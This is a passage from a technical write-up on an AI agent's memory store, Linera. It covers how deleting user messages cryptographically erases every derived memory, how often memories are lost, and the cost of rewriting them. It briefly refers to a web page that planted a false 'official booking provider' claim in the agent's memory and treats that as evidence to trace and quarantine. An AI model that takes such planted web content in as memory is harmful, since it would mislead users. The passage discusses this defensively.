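If p is 1%, a memory with four sources has about a 4% chance of disappearing (1 − 0.99⁴), and a memory with 126 sources has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁶).

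In a smaller test on two conversations, the session summaries and facts had 126 sources on average. The formula would predict a loss of 72% if every memory had that many, but it predicted 67% because the number of sources, f, varied between memories. An additional source adds less to the predicted loss when a memory already has many, because that memory is already likely to disappear.

For example, suppose half the memories have 26 sources and the other half have 226. The average is still 126, but the losses are 23% and 90%, which average about 56%. The loss therefore has to be calculated for each memory and then averaged.

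The measured loss was 64%. Results from the other tests of session summaries were also a few points below their predictions. Each result averages only three random selections of messages, and memories from the same session tend to disappear together, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Users rarely delete 1% of their messages at once, which would be about 60 of the 5,953 in the main test. But in a test on five conversations, forgetting even one message erased 58 derived memories on average.

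#### Rewriting what was lost

Much of the lost information is still in messages that the user didn't delete, so the agent can rewrite its memories from those. The new memories never had the deleted message as a parent, so the guarantee still holds.

The table shows the effect in the main test. The answer scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 100. They cover only questions whose supporting messages remained.

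| | Session summaries | Four-message windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sources per memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost after forgetting 1% | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Score after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Score after rewriting | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Score after forgetting 10% | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| Score after rewriting | 27.3 | 31.9 |

With session summaries, forgetting 1% of messages halved the answer score. Rewriting the summaries restored the score but required the model to process 169 of the 272 sessions again, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. With four-message windows, the model had to rewrite only 57 short passages.

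Rewriting works this well only if the system keeps its source records. A system that stores only extracted facts may have nothing left to rewrite from. This was also the main obstacle in Zhao and colleagues' MemoRepair tests.

Small windows performed better on these questions, but they limit what an agent can learn. A model that sees four messages at a time can't connect Alice's new address in September with her March remark about cycling. Detecting that kind of outdated memory requires comparing records from different months, which gives the resulting memory more parents.

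This problem is worse for large consolidation jobs, such as those in Anthropic's Dreams. If one model call reads 1,000 messages, a memory it writes has a 0.004% chance of surviving when the user deletes 1% of those messages. Under the sound rule, the operator would have to repeat much of the consolidation after almost every deletion. One compromise is to write most memories from small windows of messages and treat broader conclusions as temporary, rebuilding them when needed.

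### Secrecy doesn't make a memory true or safe

Linera guarantees that forgotten content is unreadable, but it doesn't check whether the remaining memories are correct. If "Alice cycles to work" went out of date, it would stay encrypted and intact until somebody noticed the change. Linera would protect the claim about the "official" booking provider in the same way.

Once someone traces that claim to the web page, puncturing the page's record would erase every stored memory the page could have influenced, within the limits of the lemma. But it would also destroy the evidence, so it may be better to take the whole closure out of use first and erase it later.

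Puncturing the store also doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. The operator still has to end or replay any session that has already loaded the forgotten content.

Erasure can temporarily make an agent less safe. Suppose Alice mentioned her nut allergy in the session where she gave her door code, and the assistant recorded the allergy only in its summary of that session. Deleting the code would also delete the summary, and the assistant might then order her a meal without checking for nuts. The software should therefore rewrite the lost memories or search the surviving messages before the assistant takes any action that could depend on those memories.
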